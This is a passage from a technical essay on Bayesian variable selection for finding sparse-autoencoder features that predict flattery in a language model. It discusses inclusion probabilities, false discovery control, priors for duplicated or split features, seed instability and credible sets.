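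The sum of 1 − PIP over the list also estimates how many entries are false. For the nine features this is 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.34 = 0.54, and dividing by nine gives an estimated false discovery proportion of 6 per cent.

A researcher can also start by fixing the acceptable proportion of false findings. *Bayesian Variable Selection with the Quasi-Posterior* (2026) ranks variables by PIP and makes the list as long as possible while keeping its average PIP above 1 minus that proportion. *Bayesian Multiple Testing for Suicide Risk in Pharmacoepidemiology* (2026), which screens prescription drugs for links to suicide, justifies a similar rule on the grounds that it minimizes expected missed findings while keeping false ones within the permitted proportion.

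| Target for the false share | Features reported | Estimated false share | Lowest PIP on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 2.5% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 9 | 6% | 0.66 |
| 15% | 10 | 11% | 0.43 |
| 20% | 11 | 18% | 0.11 |

The last row shows the weakness of using an average. The eleventh feature is probably noise, but the rule admits it because six near-certain features keep the average error probability within the target. With 100 certain features and a 10 per cent target, the rule would admit 11 features with no support. This may be acceptable if the list is a starting point for quick follow-up tests, but readers often base an interpretation on a single feature from a list. Printing the PIP beside each feature would let them see which ones have weak support.

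### How far to trust the estimate

The accuracy of the estimated false share depends on the prior. If the researcher gives all subsets equal prior probability, the list grows to about 139 features, made up of the eleven above and about 128 noise features. Those noise features have an average PIP of 0.68, so the estimated false share is about 30 per cent, while the true share is at least 92 per cent.

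Even with a sensible prior, the estimate differs from the FDR that Benjamini–Hochberg controls, which is an average over repeated data sets with the truth held fixed. *Spatially-Dependent Multiple Testing Under Model Misspecification* (2017) cites work by Müller and colleagues showing that controlling the Bayesian quantity also controls the FDR when the tests are independent. SAE features are not independent, so this result does not guarantee FDR control for a flattery screen.

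Some theoretical results treat the true effects as fixed, but in a simpler setting with independent observations and an inclusion probability estimated by empirical Bayes. Castillo and Roquain (2018), in *On spike and slab empirical Bayes multiple testing*, show that the resulting posterior can control the FDR when real effects are sparse. Selecting by a fixed PIP cut-off, as the median-probability rule does, is conservative in this setting, and its FDR tends to zero as the screen grows. Abraham, Castillo and Roquain (2021), in *Empirical Bayes cumulative ℓ-value multiple testing procedure for sparse sequences*, prove that the FDR of the rule that caps the average of 1 − PIP converges to the chosen target when real effects are sufficiently strong.

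However, the convergence is from above and very slow. For m features of which s are real, the excess over the target shrinks in proportion to log log(m/s)/log(m/s). With nine real features among 32,768, that ratio is about 0.26, and halving it would take hundreds of billions of features. We can't calculate the excess for this screen because the theorem doesn't specify the constant of proportionality, but the result suggests that a researcher who sets a 10 per cent target should expect somewhat more than 10 per cent. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to fully Bayesian priors such as the beta-binomial.

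Geneticists have tested PIPs on the similar problem of identifying which DNA variants cause a trait. *FINEMAP-miss* reports simulations in which a standard method was given incomplete data. In most PIP ranges, the share of variants that were causal was far lower than the PIPs implied. The closest parallel for SAEs is a dictionary that lacks the relevant direction. Its other features would be competing proxies for the missing one, so a high PIP for any of them would be misleading.

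Another simulation shows why a failed replication can be hard to interpret. *Genome-wide fine-mapping improves identification of causal variants* took variants with a PIP above 0.9 in a sample of 100,000 people and retested them in new samples. Only about 33 per cent passed the same threshold in a sample of equal size, but 71 per cent did in one twice as large. If most of the original findings had been false, most would not have passed in the larger sample. Many were apparently real effects close to the threshold, which a second sample of the same size can easily miss.

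### Computing the probabilities

The example needed only 32 models because the features were uncorrelated and the strong ones were obvious. When features are correlated, a feature's PIP depends on which others are in the model, and the full sum runs over 2³²⁷⁶⁸ models. Restricting the sum to models with exactly two features still leaves 537 million.

Stochastic search visits a sample of models instead. It usually starts from the empty model and adds or removes one feature at a time, spending more time on models with high posterior probability. The share of time a feature spends in the model estimates its PIP. Having more features than prompts doesn't by itself prevent the search from working, since it rarely needs to fit a model with more than a few hundred features. In their simulation, Scott and Berger enumerated every model for 11 and 20 variables and used five million steps of stochastic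 search for 50 and 100.

Current methods can handle screens far larger than 32,768 features. *Bayesian Variable Selection in a Million Dimensions* (Jankowiak, 2022) describes a sampler that favours changes to features that look relevant given the rest of the current model, then reweights its samples to remove the resulting bias. To save time, each step examines only a subset of the features, which always includes a core of promising ones. Jankowiak tested the sampler on real maize genomes with 98,385 variables and 2,267 samples, using simulated outcomes so that the truly relevant variables were known. With random variables added to bring the total to 750,000, the sampler drew 50,000 samples in about 35 minutes on one graphics processor. Selecting variables with a PIP above one half gave few false findings and few misses.

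Correlated features are the main danger for such a search. Suppose two features carry the same signal, so that either one alone explains the scores. A sampler that changes one feature at a time can only switch between them by passing through a model with both or neither, and the model with neither is very improbable. The sampler may therefore keep whichever feature it added first and give it a PIP near 1.

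Adaptive samplers can make this worse. Jankowiak compared the new method with one that uses early PIP estimates to decide which variables to try. In a test with 4,096 variables, two of them nearly interchangeable, the difference between that pair's final PIPs had a correlation of 0.998 with the difference between their initial estimates, so the adaptive sampler was mostly reproducing those estimates. Running the search several times from different starting points and comparing the PIPs would expose the problem.

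Variational inference replaces the search with an optimization. In *Rényi's α-divergence variational Bayes for spike-and-slab high-dimensional linear regression*, Bsila, Tang and Wang (2026) give each feature its own inclusion probability and a normal distribution for its coefficient. They treat the features as independent and adjust these probabilities and distributions until the approximation is as close as possible to the true posterior. The approach is fast. Carbonetto, Zhou and Stephens (2017) report in *varbvs* that their software can handle hundreds of thousands of variables and thousands of samples.

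The independence assumption makes the method fast but unreliable for near-duplicates. For two interchangeable features, the correct posterior represents that one or the other has an effect, which independent probabilities cannot express. Depending on how the method measures closeness to that posterior, it may put nearly all the probability on one feature or spread it across both. Bsila and colleagues make this measure adjustable and find that the best setting varies with the number and arrangement of real effects.

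Good predictions are weak evidence that the PIPs are right, since either of two interchangeable features predicts equally well. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* found variational inference 100 to 400 times faster than sampling on some real data sets, with similar or better predictions, but it judged its approximations mainly on prediction, so it offers limited evidence about the PIPs. For a feature screen, a fairer test would add artificial signals to real activations and check how often features with a PIP of 0.9 carry one of those signals.

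### Pre-screening, and what to count

Many researchers reduce the dictionary before they screen it. Whether that weakens the multiplicity correction depends on whether they use the behaviour score to choose which features to keep.

Enkhbayar chose the 512 features with the highest average activation without using the sentiment labels, so a researcher who did the same could set m = 512 in the prior. The threshold for a first feature would fall from 5.40 to 4.56 standard errors. However, 98 per cent of the dictionary would go untested, and Enkhbayar acknowledges that the method may miss rare but important features. Two of the ten strongest features were active on only 5 to 7 per cent of sentences and were selected because their activations were large enough to raise their averages, so other features like them may have been dropped.

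Keeping only the 512 features most correlated with flattery does not reduce the number of features searched from 32,768, because any noise feature that could pass the final test would also survive this pre-screen. With m = 512 in the prior, a noise feature would pass the 4.56 threshold in about one screen in six, some 75 times as often as under the full correction. The actual rate would be even higher, because each of the 512 correlates with the score more strongly than a typical noise feature. These correlations count as evidence under the beta-binomial prior that relevant features are common, which lowers the threshold further.

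The remedy is to keep m = 32,768 in the prior and use the pre-screen only to save computation. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (Yekutieli, 2008) explains the principle by treating selection as a form of truncated data. In one simulation, Yekutieli drew effects and observations together and selected 932 of them by their data. Ordinary 95 per cent credible intervals still covered 888 of the true effects, or 95.3 per cent. Selection did not reduce coverage because the prior described the whole pool from which the cases came, whereas a prior built for the 512 survivors leaves out the features that were screened out.

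A pre-screen on the score can also discard real features, and no later step can recover them. In the earlier example, it could discard feature B, whose coefficient of −0.4 was hidden by its correlation with feature A.

Split-and-merge methods reduce this risk only slightly. *A Bayesian Bi-Directional Splitting Framework for Variable Selection in Large Datasets* (Coats, Davies and Gupta, 2026) explains that such a method divides the variables into batches, selects leniently within each, and then runs a stricter selection on the pooled survivors. B can survive the first round if A is in the same batch, but with 64 random batches of 512 features, the chance that they share a batch is 1.6 per cent. Coats and colleagues also split the observations, which saves more time but loses information in each batch.

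The same counting applies to everything else the researcher tries. Screening one dictionary of this size at each of 12 layers means testing 393,216 features, and a single prior over all of them raises the first threshold from 5.40 to 5.84. This increase is modest, and omitting the correction would be hard to justify.

False discoveries accumulate when a researcher screens the same features repeatedly and merges the lists. *An interpretable semiparametric Bayesian machine learning model for high-dimensional circulating epigenetic signatures* (2026) selects genes in several overlapping portions of its data and warns that the bound on false discoveries holds for each list but not for their union, which includes every gene selected by at least one fit. In the flattery screen, the nine-feature list has an expected 8.46 real features and 0.54 false ones. If the researcher tried ten definitions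 of flattery, and each found the same real features but different false ones, the merged list would have about 8.5 real features and 5.4 false ones. It would be 39 per cent false, compared with an estimated 6 per cent for each separate list. Treating every pair of feature and definition as a separate hypothesis gives 327,680 hypotheses and a first threshold of 5.81. That count should also include definitions the researcher tried and abandoned.

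## When features duplicate or split one another

The counts in the last example, 32,768 features or 327,680 pairs of feature and definition, and the exchangeable beta-binomial prior both treat every feature as a separate possible explanation of flattery. But learned features often overlap. If one concept has four features in the dictionary and another has only one, the first gets four times as much prior probability among the one-feature models, whether or not it is more relevant to flattery. A dictionary can also split one concept among several features, none of which has enough evidence to pass the threshold alone.

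### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary has several narrow features in place of one broad one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an example in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 language models. One SAE with about 16,000 features had a feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with an uppercase "L". A classifier that used both features detected the letter much better than one that used a single feature. Chanin and colleagues treat such an improvement as the sign of a split. *Tree SAE* (2026), which repeats their test, requires a gain of more than 0.03 in the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy between 0 and 1.

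Split features are still easy to interpret, as Chanin and colleagues point out, but they can be hard to detect in a screen. Suppose that in the 4,096-prompt example only one feature predicts flattery, that it is rarely active, and that its estimate lies 6.5 standard errors from zero. Its PIP under the beta-binomial(1,1) prior is 0.999. Suppose instead that the dictionary splits this feature into two halves that are equally common and never active together. Each half is active on half as many prompts, so its estimate lies only 6.5/√2 = 4.6 standard errors from zero. The Bayes factor for adding one half is about 600, but the prior odds against it are 32,768 to 1. The model with both halves has a Bayes factor of about 365,000, but the prior odds against that pair are 537 million to 1. Each half gets a PIP of about 0.02, and the probability that the model contains either is 0.04, so the screen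 misses the effect even though the evidence in the data has not changed.

Absorption is harder to notice. In another Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to detect tokens starting with "s". It was active on most of them but not on "short", which had its own feature. When they set the "short" feature to zero, the network became much worse at naming the word's first letter. The effect disappeared once they removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" feature, so that feature had absorbed the information about the letter.

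The training objective causes absorption because it rewards sparsity. Since "short" always starts with "s", an SAE can represent the word with one active feature instead of two if it adds the letter's direction to the word's feature. Chanin and colleagues prove that this lowers the training loss in a simple case and demonstrate absorption on artificial data with four concepts. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one concept occurred only together with a second, the SAE learned a feature for the second that switched off whenever the first was present. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-network SAEs they tested, and changing the size or sparsity did not remove it.

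In a flattery screen, a general feature for praise might be inactive on the word "brilliant" because a feature for that word has absorbed it. If flattery depends on praise in general, the regression needs the "brilliant" feature to fit the prompts where the general feature is inactive. The coefficient of "brilliant" is then truly nonzero, so neither a strict model prior nor shrinkage will remove it. A researcher could easily mistake this for a special link between the word and flattery.

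### Features that depend on the random seed

SAE training starts from random weights, and different starting weights can produce different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and varied only the random seed. They paired each feature in one SAE with one in another. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the directions that detect the two features and between the directions that reconstruct them. A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means perpendicular.

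By this standard, two SAEs with 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent of their features. Two SAEs with 32,768 features on Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent. When nine SAEs were trained with different seeds, about 35 per cent of the features in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of the unmatched features had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Screening only one SAE can therefore miss a meaningful feature that another training run would have produced.

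Comparisons within Gemma Scope may understate the problem. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed for every SAE in the collection.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature recurred. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if one of that SAE's reconstruction directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's own. On average, features reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs, but few were close to that average. About 52 per cent reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and about 10 per cent in no more than 5 per cent.

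The 75 and 30 per cent figures are not directly comparable because Gerasimov and colleagues used a smaller network and dictionary and did not require the detecting directions to match. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow. Both studies found that older SAEs, which penalize total activation, were more stable than those that keep a fixed number of features active. In the GPT-2 study, almost none of the older type's features were unstable, but its reconstructions were less accurate.

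The amount of training data also affects how many features recur. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2 per cent with 5 million tokens to 29 per cent with 50 million. The smaller SAEs reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference, so good reconstruction does not show that an SAE's features would recur. More data does not solve the problem completely, since about 8 per cent of features in the GPT-2 study were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

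Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones and more often responded to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing unstable features had little effect on the SAE's reconstruction or the network's next-token predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable features. This is mildly reassuring for a flattery screen, since flattery probably depends on more than surface details. But an average over ordinary text is weak evidence about a feature's role in one uncommon behaviour.

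The unstable features rarely recurred individually, but the subspaces they spanned did recur. The subspace spanned by a set of directions contains every direction that can be made by combining them. North and east span the same plane as north-east and north-west, so two SAEs can describe one plane with different pairs of features. In the GPT-2 study, the main directions of one SAE's unstable features accounted for the unstable features of a second SAE almost as well as for those of the first.

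Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data. They built a dictionary of 100 known features, 20 of them confined to a two-dimensional subspace, and trained SAEs with different seeds. The other 80 features reappeared almost every time, while the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that a crowded subspace can make features unstable, although they do not claim it explains every unstable feature.

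They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, but automatic methods still produced convincing descriptions of many features. Retraining the SAE can therefore expose the dead-salmon problem when reading the features would not.

A PIP is computed for a fixed dictionary, so it does not account for the possibility that a second training run would not produce the feature.

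### What copies do to the probabilities

Overlapping features also change the PIPs within a single screen. Barbieri and colleagues analyse the extreme case, in which a regression contains several identical copies of one variable. Under a g-prior, all candidate models that contain the same other features and at least one copy have the same marginal likelihood, because it depends only on the space that the included features span, and extra copies don't change that space. By contrast, adding a useless but distinct feature would divide the marginal likelihood by about 64 with 4,096 prompts.

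This isn't true of every coefficient prior. If each copy has an independent normal prior, as in an ordinary spike-and-slab, the combined effect of j copies has j times the prior variance of one copy. The marginal likelihood then depends on the number of copies, even though the candidate models make the same range of predictions.

With the g-prior, only the model prior can discourage redundant copies. Giving all subsets equal probability does the opposite. With k copies, there are 2ᵏ − 1 ways to include at least one and only one way to include none. With 4,096 prompts, the model is more likely than not to contain the copied variable if

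z² > 2 ln(64/(2ᵏ − 1))

approximately, where z is the variable's estimate in standard errors. One copy needs an estimate of 2.88 standard errors, as before, but four copies need only 1.70. With seven copies, the right-hand side is negative, so the model probably contains the variable even if it has no correlation with the score.

Barbieri and colleagues write that any fixed prior inclusion probability favours the copied variable in this way. By their formula, however, the effect depends on the number of copies. If each feature has a 10 per cent chance of inclusion, the prior favours including at least one copy only when there are seven or more.

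Under the beta-binomial(1,1) prior, copies still make the variable easier to include, but far less than under equal probabilities. If no other feature is in the model, the prior odds of including at least one of k copies are k/(p + 1), where p is the number of other features. In a dictionary of 32,768, the odds against including any of four copies are about 8,191 to 1, compared with 32,768 to 1 for a single feature. This lowers the threshold from 5.40 to 5.13 standard errors.

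Under the beta-binomial prior, the posterior probability is instead split among the copies. Models with two or more copies have very little prior probability, so nearly all the posterior probability goes to models with exactly one. Suppose a feature lies 5.7 standard errors from zero and has a Bayes factor of 200,000. Without copies, its posterior odds are 200,000/32,768, or about 6 to 1, and its PIP is 0.86. With four indistinguishable versions in the dictionary, the odds that one belongs in the model rise to about 24 to 1, a probability of 0.96, but each version gets only a quarter of that, a PIP of 0.24.

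The median-probability rule, with its cut-off of one half, would report none of the four. The rule that limits the average of 1 − PIP would rank them below much weaker features that have no copies. Barbieri and colleagues show that the best model for prediction includes a copied variable whenever the joint probability of its copies exceeds one half. They warn that the median-probability rule can therefore perform very badly when the variable is crucial to prediction.

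With few variables, correlation usually does little harm. In a numerical study with two variables and correlations from −0.9 to 0.9, the median-probability rule chose the best predictive model in about 84 to 92 per cent of cases. When it failed, it nearly always chose a model that was too small. An SAE screen can have many more near-copies of one feature, and the PIP of each falls as their number grows.

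Most overlapping features are not exact copies, so the data can sometimes distinguish them. Suppose feature A predicts the score and feature B is only correlated with A. The table shows the typical posterior odds in favour of A over B, assuming B's estimate equals the value implied by its correlation with A.

| Correlation between A and B | A is 6 standard errors from zero | A is 12 standard errors from zero |
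|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 31 to 1 | 870,000 to 1 |
| 0.95 | 5.8 to 1 | 1,100 to 1 |
| 0.99 | 1.4 to 1 | 4.2 to 1 |

Moving from the middle column to the last takes four times as many prompts. A correlation of 0.9 is therefore a minor problem, but features with a correlation of 0.99 may remain indistinguishable in any screen of realistic size.

These correlations are between activations on the researcher's prompts, and they can differ from the cosine similarities in the seed studies. Two features with similar directions may rarely be active together if the SAE has divided one concept between them. The pressure for sparsity discourages features that always repeat each other within one dictionary, so close copies are more likely when a researcher pools several dictionaries. A screen of 12 layers could contain 12 versions of one feature, and each version would have a PIP of 0.08 if the effect's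 joint probability of 0.96 were split evenly among them.

### How many features are there?

The value of m depends on the dictionary size, which a researcher chooses before training the SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) calls that choice subjective. It compares SAEs of different sizes and divides the larger SAE's features into those that represent something new and those that resemble features of the smaller SAE.

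The threshold rises slowly as m grows, so this undermines a correction based on m less than it might seem to. The next table returns to the 4,096-prompt example. Its last column assumes the worst case, in which larger dictionaries only add copies of existing features, and gives the PIP of each copy when the copies' joint probability is 0.96.

| Dictionary size | Standard errors needed for a first feature | Copies of each feature | PIP of each copy |
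|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 5.3 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 65,536 | 5.5 | 4 | 0.24 |
| 262,144 | 5.8 | 16 | 0.06 |
| 1,048,576 | 6.0 | 64 | 0.015 |

Making the dictionary 64 times larger raises the threshold by about 0.7 standard errors. A strong effect would pass at any of these sizes if it belonged to a single feature, but it no longer passes once the probability is divided between two copies. The threshold would not rise for groups of copies, because a group of 64 features out of 1,048,576 has the same prior odds as one feature out of 16,384.

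Splitting a feature would be worse than copying it. If a larger dictionary divided a feature into four equal parts, an effect eight standard errors from zero would become four effects, each four standard errors from zero and well below the threshold of 5.5. Adding up their probabilities would not recover the effect, as the example of the two halves showed.

Recent evidence suggests that larger SAEs do not get most of their additional features by splitting existing ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding networks, which convert a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70 per cent of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in every larger SAE. Some broad features became harder to find as the dictionary grew, then returned in still larger dictionaries alongside the narrower features.

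This is compatible with the seed studies. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argue that SAEs learn the most common concepts first, and Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequently active features were the most likely to recur across seeds. The extra features of a large dictionary would then be rarer and less reproducible. But the theory assumes a suitable level of sparsity, and it is unclear whether the results extend to language model activations. Even if they do, a dictionary that contains both a broad concept and its narrower versions will have correlated features, because the broad feature is active whenever a narrow one is.

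A researcher can guard against splitting by screening a small dictionary along with a large one. Adding 16,384 features to a screen of 32,768 raises the threshold only from 5.40 to 5.47 standard errors. If the smaller dictionary has the undivided feature from the earlier example, at 6.5 standard errors, that feature gets a PIP of 0.998. But the combined screen contains more duplicate features, so the researcher also needs a way to report them together.

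### Priors that allow for overlap

A dilution prior assigns a reasonable probability to a whole cluster of redundant features and then divides it among them. Barbieri and colleagues give a formula for exact copies. If an ordinary feature has inclusion probability p₁, each of k copies gets

p₂ = 1 − (1 − p₁)^(1/k)

For p₁ = 0.1 and four copies, p₂ is about 0.026, and the probability of including at least one copy is again 0.1.

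Dilution removes the unfair advantage of copied features, but it also makes the median-probability rule less likely to select them. In the example with four versions of one feature, a diluted beta-binomial prior would lower the joint probability from 0.96 to 0.86, the value for a single uncopied feature, and each version's PIP from 0.24 to about 0.21. A dilution prior is therefore useful only if the researcher reports each cluster as a unit.

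It also requires the researcher to decide which features form a cluster. Barbieri and colleagues say that their formula works for exact copies but that the right choice for other patterns of correlation is much less clear. If feature A resembles B and B resembles C, but A and C differ noticeably, no division into clusters is obviously correct.

*Scalable Bayesian model averaging through local information propagation* (Ma, 2018) offers a more flexible way to write such priors. The prior builds a candidate model one feature at a time, and the probabilities of stopping or adding a particular feature can depend on the features already included. The researcher can therefore make other copies of a feature very unlikely to be added once the model contains one.

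The same construction can help with splits. Ma notes that the prior can force a block of variables to enter the model together, which is useful when their individual effects are small. The two halves of the split feature have a joint Bayes factor of about 365,000. If the researcher had defined 32,768 blocks in advance, including this pair, the prior odds against the pair would have been 32,768 to 1 instead of 537 million to 1. Its posterior probability would then have been 0.92, compared with 0.04 for finding either half when the prior treated them separately.

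As with pre-screening, the researcher must define the blocks without looking at the behaviour scores, for instance by grouping all features in a large dictionary that resemble the same feature in a smaller one.

### Credible sets

The sum-of-single-effects model, or SuSiE, reports indistinguishable features together without requiring the researcher to define clusters beforehand. Geneticists use it because neighbouring DNA variants often have correlations above 0.99. Yang, Tayeb and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Variable Selection in a Cox Proportional Hazards Model*, describe its prior, which writes the list of coefficients as a sum:

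β = b₁ + b₂ + … + b_L

Each bₗ has exactly one non-zero coefficient, so the model has at most L relevant features. The non-zero coefficient in each bₗ is equally likely to belong to any of the m features.

If L = 1, the posterior probability that feature j is the relevant one is

αⱼ = BFⱼ/(BF₁ + BF₂ + … + BFₘ)

where BFⱼ is the feature's Bayes factor against the model with no features. For larger L, the algorithm estimates one effect while holding the current estimates of the others fixed, then moves to the next, and repeats the cycle until the results settle.

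Each effect gets a credible set, a list of features that has a high probability of containing a relevant one. To build a 95 per cent set, the researcher adds features in order from the highest αⱼ to the lowest until their αⱼ values sum to at least 0.95. The four versions of the flattery feature each have an αⱼ of about 0.25, so the set needs all four. The researcher can then report that at least one of the four predicts flattery, but cannot tell from the data which.

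The values are 0.25 and not 0.24 because SuSiE assumes that the effect exists, so the αⱼ sum to one even in a dictionary of pure noise. In that case, a 95 per cent set would include most of the dictionary, so researchers usually discard sets with low purity. A set's purity is the smallest absolute correlation between any two of its members. *Variant selection to maximize variance explained in cis-Mendelian randomization*, for example, uses a minimum purity of 0.5.

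A group of noise features that are highly correlated with one another could pass a purity rule, so the rule does not replace the beta-binomial prior's comparison with the null model. For a single effect, this comparison is easy to compute. The beta-binomial(1,1) prior gives "no feature matters" and "exactly one feature matters" the same probability, so the posterior odds of one feature against none are the average of the m Bayes factors. For the four versions, these odds are at least 4 × 200,000/32,768, or about 24 to 1, which matches the earlier joint probability of 0.96.

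SuSiE would be practical for an SAE screen. *Fine-mapping from summary data with the “Sum of Single Effects” model* (Zou, Carbonetto and colleagues, 2022) shows how to run it from one z-score per feature and a table of correlations between features, although the full table for 32,768 features has more than a billion entries. Yang and colleagues note that the approach could easily be extended to logistic regression, which suits yes/no labels.

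The researcher must set L, the maximum number of effects in SuSiE. *Benchmarking Sparse Variable Selection Methods for Genomic Data Analyses* reports a default of ten, which is too low if dozens of features may matter. According to the same paper, SuSiE approximates ordinary Bayesian variable selection when L is much smaller than the number of variables.

The credible sets themselves may overlap. *Proteogenomic links to human metabolic diseases* reports that SuSiE sometimes returned overlapping sets, or sets with variants closely correlated with ones it had already chosen. The paper's solution was to rerun SuSiE with every maximum number of sets, L, from 2 to 10 and keep the largest L that avoided the problem. This was sensible, but it meant choosing L after seeing the results.

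Credible sets also help little with split features. SuSiE groups features that can replace one another, but the two halves of a split feature are active on different prompts, and each explains something the other does not. SuSiE would therefore treat them as two separate effects, each with only part of the evidence.

### Group findings from any posterior

Bayesian linear programming separates calculating probabilities from choosing what to report. Spector and Janson (2022), in *Controlled Discovery and Localization of Signals via Bayesian Linear Programming*, start from any posterior over the relevant features, such as one from a stochastic search under the beta-binomial prior. They then select non-overlapping groups that each probably contain at least one relevant feature. The selection favors many small groups, subject to a limit on the FDR. One way to balance the number of groups against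 their size is to count each correctly selected group of s features as 1/s of a discovery.

Suppose feature A has a PIP of 0.84, feature B has a PIP of 0.14 and a correlation of 0.95 with A, and the model almost never contains both. The probability that it contains at least one of them is about 0.98. If these are the only candidates and the researcher limits the FDR to 20 per cent, the method reports A alone, because 0.84 is high enough and a single feature is more informative than a pair. With a limit of 5 per cent, it reports the pair. It would report the four versions with a PIP of 0.24 each as one group under either limit.

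All the group probabilities come from the same posterior, so comparing millions of possible groups requires no further multiplicity correction. Spector and Janson prove that the method controls the FDR if the posterior is correct. When they applied it to existing analyses of genetic and astronomical data, power rose by 30 to 120 per cent, using a measure of power that gives more credit to smaller groups.

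The guarantee depends on the quality of the posterior. If a stochastic search gets stuck on one of four copies of a feature, the joint probability of the four may still be right, but the method would report only that copy. The method also cannot recover a split feature if the prior makes both halves improbable.

### When to name a group or a subspace

A researcher can name a single feature if its PIP is high and no other feature has nearly the same activations on the prompts. If the PIP is low but the joint probability of several correlated features is high, the researcher should attribute the finding to the group and list all its members. Naming only the one with the clearest description would suggest more precision than the data support. If the members are parts of a split feature, the researcher should name the block defined before the screen.

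A claim about the network, rather than about one dictionary, also requires evidence that the feature recurs when the SAE is retrained. Even a few retrained SAEs help. With four new SAEs, a feature that reappears in 95 per cent of training runs has an 81 per cent chance of appearing in all four, while one that reappears in 5 per cent has an 81 per cent chance of appearing in none. The researcher should then repeat the flattery screen on the new dictionaries, since a feature with a matching direction can have a different PIP.

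If individual features do not recur but the space they span does, the researcher should make the claim about the subspace. To test this, the researcher replaces the features with the activations' coordinates along a few perpendicular directions that span the same space. The g-prior penalizes each coordinate, so with 4,096 prompts a three-dimensional subspace starts with a penalty of 64³, or about 262,000. If the researcher chose the subspace from 1,000 candidates, its coordinates would together need to provide as much evidence as one coordinate 6.2 standard errors from zero. This threshold is higher than the 5.4 for a single feature, but a strong effect could pass it.

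The subspace must be small for such a claim to be informative. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable GPT-2 features together had an effective dimension of 59 to 65 per cent of the activation space, so saying that flattery depends on something in that region would rule out very little. A subspace of two or three dimensions that recurs across seeds and predicts flattery in each new dictionary would be a much more specific finding, even if no single feature within it appeared twice.

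## When some features are likelier candidates than others

Even a dictionary without duplicate or split features would contain some candidates that are better than others. A feature labelled "compliments" is more likely to explain flattery than one for Arabic text, but the beta-binomial prior gives both the same inclusion probability. In Berger and colleagues' terms, an SAE dictionary mixes a short list of legitimate candidates with a long list of junk. A researcher who can roughly identify the legitimate candidates can require less evidence for them and apply the full correction to the rest.

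Several facts about a feature are available before anyone looks at the behaviour scores: its text label, its layer, how often it is active, whether it reappears when the SAE is retrained, and whether an earlier study linked it to something similar. All of them should be used with care. Hoang and Chatterjee (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, warn that features with clear descriptions may have weak or unexpected effects on the network's output. This matters less for a regression, which estimates what predicts the score, than for a claim about intervention effects.

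Dictionary size and layer matter too. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, counted the features in one layer of Gemma-2-2B that noticeably influence the network's output on ordinary text. They set the cut-off so that 2 per cent of the features (328) passed in a dictionary of 16,384. In a dictionary 64 times larger, only 1,427 features (0.14 per cent) passed the same cut-off. This supports a lower inclusion probability for features from very large dictionaries, at least on ordinary text. However, the influence score that marked the top 2 per cent fell 20-fold between layers 1 and 23, so anyone who applied one cut-off to every layer would wrongly conclude that the late layers contain few influential features.

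### Unlikely to matter, or hard to detect

It is easy to make the same mistake with firing frequency, because rare features need larger effects to be detected. Suppose a feature is active on 0.1 per cent of prompts, or about four of 4,096, and raises the flattery score by one noise standard deviation each time. Its estimated effect will typically be about 2 standard errors from zero, compared with 32 for a feature that has the same effect but is active on half the prompts.

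A more generous prior would hardly help the rare feature. Under the beta-binomial(1,1) prior, the feature must raise the score by about 2.7 noise standard deviations to be selected. If the prior odds against it were only 99 to 1, it would still have to raise the score by 2.1 standard deviations. Adding prompts on which the feature is active would help much more, and the researcher can choose those prompts without looking at any scores.

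A low PIP for a rare feature is also easy to misread. Suppose typical effects under the coefficient prior are about one noise standard deviation per activation, and both features have estimates of exactly zero. The odds in favour of the common feature then fall by a factor of 32, but those of the rare feature fall only by a factor of 2.3, because four active prompts provide little information. The g-prior with g = n would divide both odds by 64. Under this prior, the rare feature would typically shift the score by more than 30 noise standard deviations when active, so the absence of such a shift counts as strong evidence that the feature is irrelevant.

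### An inclusion probability for each feature

To use what they know about features, researchers can replace the shared inclusion probability p with one that depends on each feature's covariates:

pⱼ = 1/(1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁wⱼ₁ + … + b_q wⱼ_q)))

Here wⱼ₁ to wⱼ_q are the q covariates of feature j. The first might be 1 if the label concerns praise and 0 otherwise. Raising a covariate by one unit multiplies the prior odds of inclusion by the exponential of its coefficient, so b₁ = 1.6 would give praise features about five times the odds of others. The prior probability of a candidate model is the product of pⱼ over the features it includes and 1 − pⱼ over those it leaves out, averaged over a prior on the b's. *Empirical Bayes for Data Integration* uses this formula to bring a list of genes that mattered in mice into a study of human colon cancer.

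The intercept b₀ sets the baseline inclusion probability, as p did. If the other coefficients are zero and b₀ has a standard logistic distribution, p is uniform between 0 and 1, which gives the beta-binomial(1,1) prior again. The multiplicity correction therefore still applies, so a large number of irrelevant features lowers the inclusion probability of all the others.

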